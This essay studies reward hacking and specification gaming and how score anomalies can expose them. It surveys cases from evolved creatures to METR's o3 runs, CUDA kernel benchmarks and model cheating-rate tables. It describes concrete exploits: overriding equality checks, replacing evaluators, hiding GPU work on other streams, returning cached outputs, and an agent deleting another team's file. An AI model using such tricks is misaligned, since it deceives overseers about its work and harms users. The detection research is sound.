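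The spreadsheet has columns for a description, a video and the sources, but none for the score or how the gaming was discovered. Only three of the 62 descriptions include a score, and none includes the score the researchers expected, so sorting the cases requires more detailed accounts. A case is loud if the score alone would probably have led someone to inspect the episode. It is modest if the score beat the forecast by no more than good training might, and quiet if the score was no higher than an honest success would earn. These classifications are judgments, because few reports include the spread of scores needed to compute a residual.

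### Scores that jumped

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play it with an evolution strategy, a simple method that repeatedly makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, plays a game with each and averages the best 50. In the best of three five-hour runs, the network learned to finish the first level and then hop about, apparently at random. The platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly 1 million before time ran out, without the game moving on to the second level. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was around 24,000.

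The trick failed in 22 of the 30 test games. The average score was 263,242 with a spread of 433,050, which fits eight games of a little under a million points and 22 of a few thousand. Each of those eight scores was about 40 times the old record. The jump was visible only in the summed rewards, because the on-screen counter resets after 99,999.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator whose errors grew when anything moved fast. Some twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at speeds that Lehman and colleagues call unrealistic, though they give no figure. Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different fault, which threw them into the air when they knocked two corners of their bodies together. In a later project, soft robots evolved to have very few cells, which made the simulator take longer time steps. The robots sank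 into the floor between steps, and the force that corrected this pushed them along.

Peter Krčah's jumping creatures are the clearest case of a score leading someone to an exploit. Krčah first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and some motionless towers. To rule out the towers, he instead scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores then improved almost tenfold. When he watched the high scorers, he saw long poles with heavy heads that kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

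In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design software that brakes the cable aircraft hook when they land on a carrier. He expected good solutions to take many generations, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. The evolved programs were producing forces too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

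GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by digital evolution, produced a similar burst of perfect scores. Its score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores at once, although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the files, leaving nothing to compare against, so it and all its peers received perfect scores. The peers themselves contained no trick, so in a case like this a reader also has to check what ran earlier.

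*World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes an agent that learned to dodge fireballs in the game Doom by training inside a neural network that imitated the game. In some versions of this simulator, the agent scored a perfect 2,100 most of the time, while the best reported score in the real game was 820 ± 58. Taking 58 as the usual spread, the residual is 22. The agent had found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, and it did worse than random play in the real game. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that this weakness in learned simulators may be why many earlier researchers did not fully replace real environments with them.

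A success rate can also jump. One test in the dungeon game NetHack is to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several floors down. Earlier methods often failed. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent trained by Klissarov and colleagues succeeded 40% of the time, and that the researchers then read its episodes and found it was staying on the first floor. There it killed and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the scorer counted this as a success because it checked only what appeared on the screen.

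The most recent case involves ACES, a system that uses language models to invent programming puzzles. Its developers used it to build a benchmark of 250 hard Python puzzles and gave each model ten attempts at each one. An answer passes if the puzzle's checking function returns "true". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b beat strong rivals by enough that the developers inspected its answers, and they found that more than 10% of its solutions were exploits. A common exploit in the benchmark was to return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so every comparison in the checker succeeds.

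In this case the model's average score was surprisingly high, since a single pass stands out only on a puzzle that honest attempts rarely or never solve. One such puzzle in effect asked for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, which has none. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, answered with fake numbers that had their own rules of arithmetic. Anyone who recognised the theorem would have known that a pass was false.

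The developers then wrote a detector that examines an answer's code and ignores its score, and extended the test to about 80 models. The detector found exploits in models that had not stood out. Phi-4-reasoning-plus produced 114 exploits in 2,500 attempts. These could have raised its pass rate by at most 4.6 percentage points, which is too small a gain to prompt an investigation.

### A boat that did slightly better than people

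In the racing game CoastRunners, a boat earns points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* reports that the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way.

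That is a modest gain over a forecast based on human scores. If human scores typically vary by 20%, the residual is 1, and trained agents often beat people at Atari games by playing honestly. The score would have stood out more against a forecast based on the highest score possible in a normal race, because OpenAI also reported that the circling boat scored more than anyone could by completing the course normally. Someone who had worked out that limit beforehand would have known at once that the boat was not racing.

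### Scores that looked normal

Some exploits produce the score that researchers hope for. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising in the first experiments and the team "thought training was progressing as planned". When the researchers watched the battles, they saw agents running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in player then took over and fought quite well. In other runs, the researchers rewarded damage to enemy units, and the agents let the enemy's shields regrow so they could damage the shields again.

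An exploit that fools a judge by appearance can't score much higher than honest work. In one experiment, people compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to be holding the object. At best, this trick could earn about the same rating as a real grasp. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

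Exploits that avoid a loss stand out even less. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a program called PlayFun that pauses Tetris indefinitely when it is about to lose, which leaves its score unchanged. The list also includes an agent that stays on the first floor in Elevator Action and repeatedly kills the same enemy for a small reward. A forecast based on a competent player would probably be higher than either score.

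Measuring for too short a time can also hide an exploit. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolution to configure a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. The winner had a nearly perfect score, as a real oscillator would, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady for the two milliseconds that the scorer sampled.

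In one case, digital organisms gamed a test by scoring low. Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to halt when they received the test's fixed inputs, so they appeared not to copy themselves at all. Ofria noticed only because copying rates in the main population began to rise. Searching for high test scores would have missed these organisms, but comparing the population's copying rate with a forecast would have revealed the change.

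| Case | Expected | Obtained | How it came to light | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert bug | Record of about 24,000 | Nearly 1 million | Researchers watched the games | Loud |
| Twitching swimmers | Ordinary swimming speed | Unrealistic speed, no figure | Not recorded | Loud |
| Pole-shaped jumpers | Jumps of about 7 cm | Almost ten times better | Krčah saw the scores, then watched | Loud |
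| Aircraft brake | Slow progress | Nearly perfect almost at once | Feldt distrusted the scores | Loud |
| Deleted answer files | Gradual repair | Many perfect scores together | The programs were still broken | Loud |
| Doom simulator | Best real score of 820 | 2,100 | The agent failed in the real game | Loud |
| NetHack Oracle | Frequent failure | 40% success | Researchers read the episodes | Loud |
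| gpt-oss-120b puzzles | Close to rival models | A clear lead | Developers inspected the answers | Loud on average, mostly quiet per episode |
| CoastRunners boat | Human score | 20% higher | Obvious on screen | Modest |
| StarCraft agents | Steady improvement | Steady improvement | Researchers watched the battles | Quiet |
| Robot hand | Rating of a real grasp | About the same | Not recorded | Quiet |
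| Paused Tetris | A loss | No change in score | Obvious on screen | Quiet |
| Evolved radio | Score of a real oscillator | Nearly perfect | Oscilloscope | Quiet |
| Organisms playing dead | Normal copying rate | No copying in the test | Rates rose outside the test | Quiet |

### What makes a score jump

In Q\*bert, the score had no upper limit and the agent could use the same fault again and again, and both seem to have contributed to the jump. The aircraft brake, the deleted files, the Doom simulator and the Oracle all had a maximum score, but their exploits still stood out because honest attempts scored far below it. Each exploit replaced the measurement, so the agent got the maximum score however hard the task was. On an easy task, the same kind of exploit would not stand out. In another GenProg project, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg passed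 them with a program that always returned an empty list. Since GenProg often repairs programs successfully, a perfect score would not have looked odd.

Being able to repeat an exploit isn't enough either. Suppose a loop earns $c$ points every $\tau$ seconds, while honest play earns $g$ points per second. Over the same length of time, the loop's score divided by the honest score is

$$\frac{c/\tau}{g}.$$

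When a loop and honest play last equally long, the ratio of their scores depends only on how fast each earns points. The loop's score then stands out only if the loop earns points much faster. The boat earned points roughly 1.2 times as fast as people did, if they played for as long as the agent. If honest play ends early, at a finish line or when the player runs out of lives, the ratio of scores also grows with the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues allowed 25,000 steps per game, and with a tenth of that the Q\*bert bug might have produced a score nearer 100,000.

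How quickly the exploit appears also matters. Feldt was suspicious of nearly perfect braking because it came so early. The same score after thousands of generations would have looked like success. If the forecast is a running estimate with update fraction $\alpha$, and returns rise by $\delta$ per attempt, the residual settles at $\delta/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent that steadily gains 4 spreads over 100 attempts never produces a residual above 0.4, while one that finds the whole exploit at once produces an initial residual of 4. The StarCraft rewards may have escaped notice because they rose the way rewards do when an agent is learning.

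### Startling scores from honest work

Lehman and colleagues also collected legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. In one experiment, digital organisms earned points for following a trail of nutrients and lost some for stepping off it. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many and lose a little. But one organism evolved a step counter, stopped exactly at the end and got a perfect score. A score above the supposed limit therefore sometimes means the limit was wrong. An evolved lens system also beat supposedly optimal designs by a factor of two, but it included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

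A suspiciously small solution is just as ambiguous a clue, because it can be either an exploit or a valid result. Kai Ellefsen and colleagues evolved small neural networks to learn which foods were poisonous, and some scored well with almost no connections. These networks exploited the fact that the experiment always alternated food and poison, so they could ignore the items and reverse their last response. Babak Hodjat's system solved a signal-routing problem with seemingly too few rules. He expected to find a bug in the scoring, but the solution was correct in every possible case. It saved rules by relying on the order in which the software evaluated them.

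Hodjat could settle the question because his problem had few enough cases to test them all. Games between people and machines also provide a strong check. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat leading professionals by a margin that people in the poker world had not believed possible, according to its co-creator Noam Brown. It sometimes bet around $10,000 when there was only about $100 in the pot, which players associated with bad poker. The professionals still lost, even though the developers gave them a record every evening of all the cards Libratus had held that day. Many professionals now make such bets.

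Without a decisive check, experts can disagree about the same behaviour. Antoine Cully and colleagues used an algorithm to find the fastest way for a six-legged robot to walk with each combination of foot contact. They assumed it couldn't walk without its feet touching the ground, but it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Joel Lehman and colleagues list this as a valid solution. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet off the ground. They call this an exploit and compare it to the elbow-walking robot. Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both collections.

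An accurate score can still come from a solution nobody wants. A neural network controlling the magnets of an experimental fusion reactor kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists on the project had thought impossible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the developers not to use the method again. The score was accurate but did not account for the strain. Krakovna and colleagues place desirable surprises, such as a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo, on a spectrum with exploits and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

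### Why the catalogues cannot measure recall

A catalogue contains only exploits that someone noticed, and an odd score is one reason people notice, so the share of its cases with scores that stood out does not measure the recall of a search by score. Lehman and colleagues asked specifically for surprises, which they define as outcomes that differ significantly from expectations, so their collection could not include an exploit that looked like ordinary success to everyone.

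Suppose a share $\lambda$ of all exploits are loud, and people notice a fraction $a$ of the loud ones and $b$ of the rest. The loud share of the catalogue is then

$$c = \frac{\lambda a}{\lambda a + (1-\lambda)b}.$$

Suppose half the cases in a catalogue are loud, meaning their scores would have stood out. If people notice 90% of loud exploits and 10% of others, then 10% of all exploits are loud. If they notice 30% of the others, 25% of all exploits are loud. Nobody knows the actual rates, so the same catalogue is consistent with a search for unexpectedly high rewards finding half of all exploits or very few.

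Another bias may work in the opposite direction. People share entertaining stories, and a burning boat going in circles is more entertaining than a suspicious number in a log. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. Many of the quiet cases also come from games and simulators, where a few seconds of video can reveal the exploit. A coding agent's transcript may take an hour to read, so quiet exploits by such agents are probably underrepresented in the catalogues.

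The catalogues also provide little evidence about false alarms. Krakovna screens submissions to her list and leaves out solutions that are surprising but don't game the specification. The other two collections include some of these, but only remarkable ones. A training run that scored unexpectedly well because of a better learning rate would also cause a false alarm, but nobody would write it up.

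Hindsight also makes the verdicts less certain. Hardly any researchers wrote down a forecast beforehand, so the expected scores mostly come from their memories or from earlier records. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, but such a survey would miss exploits that surprised no one.

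Measuring recall requires a way to find exploits without using the score. The ACES developers' detector does this, at least for the tricks it recognises. For each exploit it found on their benchmark, someone could check how likely an honest pass was on that puzzle. The share of exploits on puzzles with a very low honest pass rate would show how many a search by score could have found.

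## What evaluators and developers found by inspecting very high scores

METR has come closest to trying a search by score in practice. In 2025 it looked for reward hacking both by score and by having a model read transcripts, and it compared the two methods' findings on one set of runs. Developers of GPU software have also encountered reward hacking in training and benchmarking. They have an advantage that few fields share, because the hardware limits how fast a legitimate program can run.

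### Two filters for two sets of tasks

RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended research problems, scores an agent on how far it can improve a metric, such as a program's running time. METR staff read o3's anomalously high-scoring runs and found reward hacking in three families of tasks. They then read every o3 run in those families and found far more, because many attempts at reward hacking had failed and so scored low. High scores were therefore more useful for identifying the affected tasks than for finding every run that involved reward hacking. Staff did not read every run in families where no hack produced a very high score, so the number of attempts in those families is unknown.

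METR could not use this filter on HCAST, a separate set of software tasks. Many HCAST tasks are scored only as pass or fail, and no score can exceed 1, so a run that cheats to reach 1 gets the same score as an honest success. METR instead gave the transcripts to a monitor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short prompt to look for cheating, identify the step where it happened and estimate how likely it was that the agent cheated on purpose.

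METR says both filters have very high false-positive rates but gives no figures. It used them only to cut the runs down to a number that staff could read.

Using a crude monitor, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, and that harder tasks or different supporting software may also have contributed. Detection also differed, since staff read whole families of RE-Bench runs instead of relying on the monitor. That difference can explain only part of the gap, because the monitor would have had to miss about 98% of the hacks on HCAST to account for all of it.

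The successful hacks METR describes would have topped any list of scores. Besides the GPU routine that returned the scorer's own answer, o3 wrote one that changed how PyTorch, the software library the scorer used, tests whether two results are equal, so that every answer counted as correct. The routine took about 0 milliseconds because it computed nothing. On a competitive programming task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success, submitted a trivial program and scored 100% accuracy.

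Inspection did not explain every suspicious score. One RE-Bench task allows only a small set of PyTorch operations, but its scorer enforces the rule badly, and models that used forbidden operations often scored very high. METR left the task out of its counts because it could not tell whether the models had learned to break the rule or had simply forgotten it. The distinction matters less for repairing the scorer, which has the same fault either way.

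### Estimating what both filters missed

METR ran both filters on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both filters caught the same two real cases of reward hacking. The monitor alone caught two more and the score filter alone caught one, for a total of five.

Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish. Applied to METR's runs, this method, called capture-recapture, starts from the monitor's four cases. The score filter also found two of those four, so its recall is perhaps 50%. It found three cases in all, and three is half of six. In general, if the two searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases and have $m$ in common,

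$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{3 \times 4}{2} = 6.$$

That would leave one undiscovered case. By the same reasoning the monitor's recall is two out of three.

The sample is far too small for these figures to mean much. The 95% confidence interval for two successes out of four is 7% to 93%, so the data hardly constrain the score filter's recall. If the filter had missed one of the two shared cases, the estimate would have been 8.

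The formula also assumes that the searches are independent, and a larger sample would not fix that. A blatant hack tends to produce both an absurd score and a transcript that gives it away, while a subtle one may escape both filters. Suppose there were 20 hacks, 5 of them blatant and 15 subtle, and that the score filter finds each blatant hack with probability 60%, the monitor finds each with probability 80%, and neither ever finds a subtle one. On average the score filter would find 3 hacks and the monitor 4, with 2.4 in common, which is close to what METR saw. The formula would then estimate 5 hacks in total instead of 20. Failed attempts cause the same error. METR takes the disagreement between its filters as a sign that it may have significantly underestimated the amount of hacking.

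A more reliable check is to read a random sample of the runs that no filter flagged. METR's pilot with OpenAI included such a sample. METR built a classifier that looks for reward hacking in a model's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 past queries to o3. OpenAI then shared the 15 with the highest scores and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about reward hacking. But ten random queries are too few to estimate well how many hacks the classifier missed. Even if all ten were clean, the share of hacks among the 2,737 unflagged queries could be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean queries.

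### Impossible speedups and real ones

A kernel is a short program that runs on a GPU. Developers usually judge one by its speedup over a reference program, but a broken timer or correctness test can make the measured speedup enormous.

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that wrote CUDA kernels. The company said the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. It had read these speedups as success, but their size made outsiders suspicious within about a day. People who tried the published kernels soon found that some of the gains were false, and one user measured a kernel as three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a fault in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

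A very large speedup can also be real. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* describes agents writing three kernels for parts of the DeepSeek language models. One kernel sends each piece of text to a few specialised subnetworks. In early runs on it, the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000× because the agents were returning stored outputs. After such tricks were banned, the agents' best kernel was 93 times faster than the PyTorch version. For another kernel, the study reports a speedup of 1,101× as genuine.

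That second kernel picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens for the model to attend to. If a text has no more than 2,048 tokens, the kernel picks all of them and doesn't need to calculate their relevance. The agents' kernel checks the length and skips the calculation for these short texts, while the PyTorch version always performs it. In 69 of the 128 test cases, every text was short enough to skip the calculation, and speedups in those cases ranged from 477× to 5,366×.

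A better forecast doesn't separate the two results either. FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels, is 47 times faster than PyTorch on the first task and 52 times faster on the second. Against FlashInfer, the false speedup was at least 21× and the genuine one was 21×. They can be told apart only by explaining how the kernel saves time. The people on the project did not read the kernel code, so their confidence rests on an exact correctness test, rules against cheating in the agents' instructions and a plausible explanation. A contest's organisers did test the first kernel independently and measured a gain of 1.71× over FlashInfer, compared with 1.97× in the team's test.

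Skipping work is an exploit when the condition for skipping it doesn't guarantee a correct result. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) re-examined KernelBench, a popular set of 250 kernel-writing problems. The largest speedup they saw was 374×, from a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test data contained no negative numbers, and the kernel returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the shape used in the test. Changing the signs of the numbers exposed the exploit, but varying the shape would not have, because the kernel ran a proper ReLU on any other shape.

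In this case, evaluators could have detected the gaming from a physical limit, without reading the code. The test array holds 1.6 billion numbers, and a legitimate kernel has to read and write all of them, about 12.9 gigabytes in total. The GPU can move 4.8 terabytes a second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. If PyTorch ran at that limit, GPT-5.5's kernel took 0.007 milliseconds.

### A training run that checked sudden gains

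During training, rewarding a false speedup also reinforces the trick that produced it. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster kernels for the KernelBench problems, with the speedup as its reward. In their first version, 82 of the 250 kernels exploited the timer. A GPU can process several queues of jobs, called streams, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. The kernels moved their work to other streams, which raised the average measured speedup across the benchmark to 18× without changing the real speed.

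After repairs, the average speedup was 3.12× and the median was 1.42×. If the 168 kernels that did not use the trick also averaged 3.12× in the first version, the 82 that did must have averaged about 48×, though a few very large values could account for much of that. Three quarters of the final kernels were no more than 2.25 times faster than PyTorch, so many of the 82 would probably have stood out. Some legitimate kernels would have stood out too, since the fastest final kernel reached 120×.

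In the repaired training run, Li and colleagues check surprising gains for reward hacking. When the reward makes what they call a significant leap, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, reads the new kernel and judges whether it exploits the reward. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identifies reward hacking more than 60% of the time. Li and colleagues don't report how large a leap triggers a check or how many legitimate kernels the judge wrongly flags.

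The 60% detection rate applies only to hacks that DeepSeek-R1 reads. If four out of five exploits caused a large enough jump in reward, the two steps together would catch roughly half. An exploit may be checked several times before its reward becomes normal. If three checks were independent, the chance that all three miss it would be about 6%. The true figure is likely to be higher, because a judge that misunderstands a trick once will probably misunderstand it again.

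To help with this, Li and colleagues add each newly discovered hack to a database. When DeepSeek-R1 examines a kernel, it receives the three most similar cases from the database as examples. Catching a hack once therefore makes later copies easier to recognise. The database helps least when an exploit first appears, which is also when the jump in reward is largest.

Timing noise also causes false alarms. Even on a GPU reserved for a single kernel, Li and colleagues saw occasional large speedups that were flukes. When a kernel is more than three times faster than the reference, or more than twice as fast as the previous best, they time it again on another GPU of the same type and accept the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. Repeating the measurement is an easy first step that should remove flukes before anyone starts reading code, but it would not catch the stream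 trick, which works equally well on every GPU.

The last safeguard, reward smoothing, limits how much the agent can learn from any one success. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ from each reward, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ and cuts off anything beyond a limit $k$:

$$r_{\text{smooth}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\,-k,\,k\right), \qquad k = 1.5.$$

With a limit of 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, an exploit that scores eight above it counts the same as honest work that scores 1.5 above it. Li and colleagues justify the limit by saying that a 1.5× speedup is already a significant improvement, but the limit is measured in standard deviations, so the two numbers are unrelated.

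Smoothing may also have less effect than it appears to. The description suggests that rewards are smoothed before GRPO normalizes them within each group. If one attempt is an exploit and the other seven tie, the exploit lands 2.65 standard deviations above the group mean however small its lead, so clipping its reward beforehand changes nothing. Clipping after normalization would reduce this to 1.5, but the exploit would still be the best-rewarded attempt in its group, and the agent would still learn it, only more slowly. Anyone who smooths rewards and also wants to search them would need to save the original values, because the clipped ones no longer show which gains were extraordinary.

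### Working out the fastest possible time

The ReLU calculation was easy because ReLU is a single simple operation. Lin and colleagues automated this calculation for the 235 problems in SOL-ExecBench, many of which chain several operations together.

Their tool runs the PyTorch reference program and records each operation and the shape of its data. It then rewrites every operation in a standard index notation that shows how much arithmetic is involved. If an operation is new to the tool, a language model writes the conversion rule, and the tool tests the rule by comparing its output with PyTorch's. Finally, the tool counts the operations and bytes for the formula given earlier, assuming that an ideal kernel would keep intermediate results on the chip.

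The sample routine with a limit of 0.06 milliseconds is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. It moves about 126 megabytes and does about 54 billion operations, or 427 per byte. At 8 terabytes a second, moving the data takes only 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit.

This forecast picks out different runs than speedup does. Across the benchmark, the correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit was only 0.10 on logarithmic scales. A kernel can be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the hardware's minimum time.

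Because the tool ignores the values in the data, its limit can be far too strict. One of the CUDA-L1 kernels multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. The reference program carries out the full multiplication, zeros included, while the CUDA-L1 kernel only scales each row and runs 64 times faster. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a limit based on the reference program's roughly 137 billion operations would be 0.15 milliseconds at the rate in the previous example. Reading and writing the matrix takes only 0.017 milliseconds, so a legitimate kernel could run about nine times faster than the limit allows.

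### Which exploits a speed limit would miss

Lin and colleagues sorted the 589 kernels that failed their checks (14.5% of submissions) by mechanism. They did not say how many ran faster than the limit, but the mechanisms roughly indicate the number.

| Exploit | Rejected | Effect on the measured time | Would a speed limit catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision than the task requires | 259 | Often cuts it to about half | Only if the kernel was already near the limit |
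| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | Whatever the agent chooses | Only if the fake time is too short |
| Hiding work on another stream | 100 | Leaves out some or all of the work | Yes, if it hides most of the work |
| Returning a stored output | 67 | Leaves only the time to copy the output | Yes for heavy arithmetic, often no otherwise |
| Other tricks, such as background threads | 29 | Often close to zero | Usually |

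Lower precision was the most common exploit, at 44% of the rejections, and it is also the hardest to catch this way. An agent computes with 16-bit numbers where the task calls for 32-bit ones, then converts the result back. This halves the data the kernel has to move, and on recent NVIDIA hardware it roughly doubles the rate of matrix arithmetic compared with the fast 32-bit mode. An exploit that makes a kernel $g$ times faster beats the limit only if the honest version takes less than $g$ times the limit. With $g = 2$, this check misses the exploit unless the honest version already runs in less than twice the limit.

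Most kernels may not be that close. SOL-ExecBench scores a kernel that takes time $T_k$ by comparing it with a baseline time $T_b$ and the limit $T_{\text{SOL}}$:

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{SOL}})}.$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. The optimiser's accepted kernels had a median score of 0.732. If the baseline takes five times as long as the limit, a kernel with that score takes about 2.5 times as long. Lowering the numerical precision could cut its time to about 1.2 times the limit and raise its score to roughly 0.95, which is physically possible and looks like excellent engineering.

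Lower precision is not always cheating, either. Lin and colleagues allow it where the input and output types match and the result stays within tight error limits, because some problems do not need all 32 bits. A reviewer needs to know how much accuracy the task requires and cannot learn that from the time alone.

Kernels that copy stored outputs can escape detection for a different reason. Copying an old answer means reading it and writing it once. A legitimate kernel for an operation like ReLU reads an input of the same size and writes the output once, so the fastest possible times for the two are about the same. On a problem with heavy arithmetic, copying is much faster than any legitimate kernel could be, so the exploit is immediately obvious.

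If a speed limit caught every type of exploit except lower precision, it would find 330 of the 589, or 56%. The actual figure is probably lower, because some agents will fake a believable time or hide only part of the work. The 589 also include only the exploits that the other checks found.

One advantage of a speed limit over those checks is that it works even when nobody understands the code. Some agents submitted precompiled machine code disguised as text, which someone reviewing the source cannot read. In another case, a kernel computed and filled in the correct answer on its first run, then did nothing on the timed runs, because of an obscure interaction between two software libraries. Someone reading the code could easily miss this, but a time near zero reveals it.

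High speedups also helped expose flawed problems before anyone used the benchmark. Lin and colleagues ran their optimiser on every candidate problem, found some with ambiguous definitions that let an agent gain speed without writing a better kernel, and removed them. This kind of search tests the tasks more than the agents, and a false alarm only means rereading a problem's definition.

### When the reference is at fault

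In three KernelBench problems, the operations always produce zero, whatever the input. In one, a step replaces every positive number with zero and the next does the same to every negative number. A model that notices this can return zeros at once and record a speedup of 30× to 200×. This is a flaw in the task and not cheating by the agent, because the answer is mathematically correct. No stricter test could reject it, so Zhang, Yu and colleagues removed the problems. A search by score would find all three quickly.

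A slow reference program is harder to notice because it raises many scores by a little. Since 2020, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a mode that multiplies matrices faster with almost no loss of accuracy, and PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code. KernelBench left it off in the reference, so a kernel that merely used it looked like an improvement. After Zhang, Yu and colleagues turned the mode on, GPT-5.5's average speedup on problems that chain several operations fell from 1.67× to 0.88×. Tests with altered input values lowered it only to 0.85×. None of the seven models they tested beat PyTorch on average under the corrected rules.

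The slow reference alone distorted results on 21% of the problems. Another 12% had only exploits that the new tests caught by altering the inputs, and 2% had both. A good kernel might achieve a speedup of 1.67×, so a reader who checked only the highest speedups would have found the 374× ReLU but missed the slow reference, which changed the benchmark's overall conclusion.

After both corrections, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, examine the code of each one, and both flagged the same six. Human reviewers found that two were legitimate and four were exploits. Those four were less than 1% of the fast kernels, so once the tests had improved, a modest speedup was very weak evidence of cheating.

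The audit may have missed some exploits, because humans reviewed only the kernels that both models flagged. An exploit that fooled either model would have passed. GPT-5.5 also judged its own kernels as well as other models'. If the audit had counted the kernels that each model flagged alone, with a human verdict on each, it would have allowed the same capture-recapture estimate as METR's data, from a much larger set.

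### How often current models cheat

The precision of any filter depends on how common cheating is, and that now varies widely between models. The most recent comparison comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched on December 1, 2026. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker lists Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. The other rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

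| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The filter in the earlier example with heavy-tailed scores flags 84% of exploits and 2.9% of honest runs. Its precision would be 19% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 98% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A lab that tuned its threshold on one model would have to retune it for the next, even when both came from the same developer.

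These precision figures assume that every cheating run earns a surprising score, which is unlikely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share, and the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The deletion did free the space, so a scorer that measured only free space would have recorded an ordinary success. Gray Swan counts such cases because it tests for crossed boundaries as well as score tampering, so its rates are higher than the rate of exploits that a search by score could find.

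The lowest rates are also uncertain. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and in none of the others would average 0.8% over 25 scenarios. A different choice of scenarios could easily double that average or bring it to zero.

Measuring these rates requires a way to recognise cheating, and Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human readers and language model judges can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in a set of command-line tasks, so that a program can record whenever an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, though an agent may be more or less inclined to use the accidental ones in ordinary tasks.

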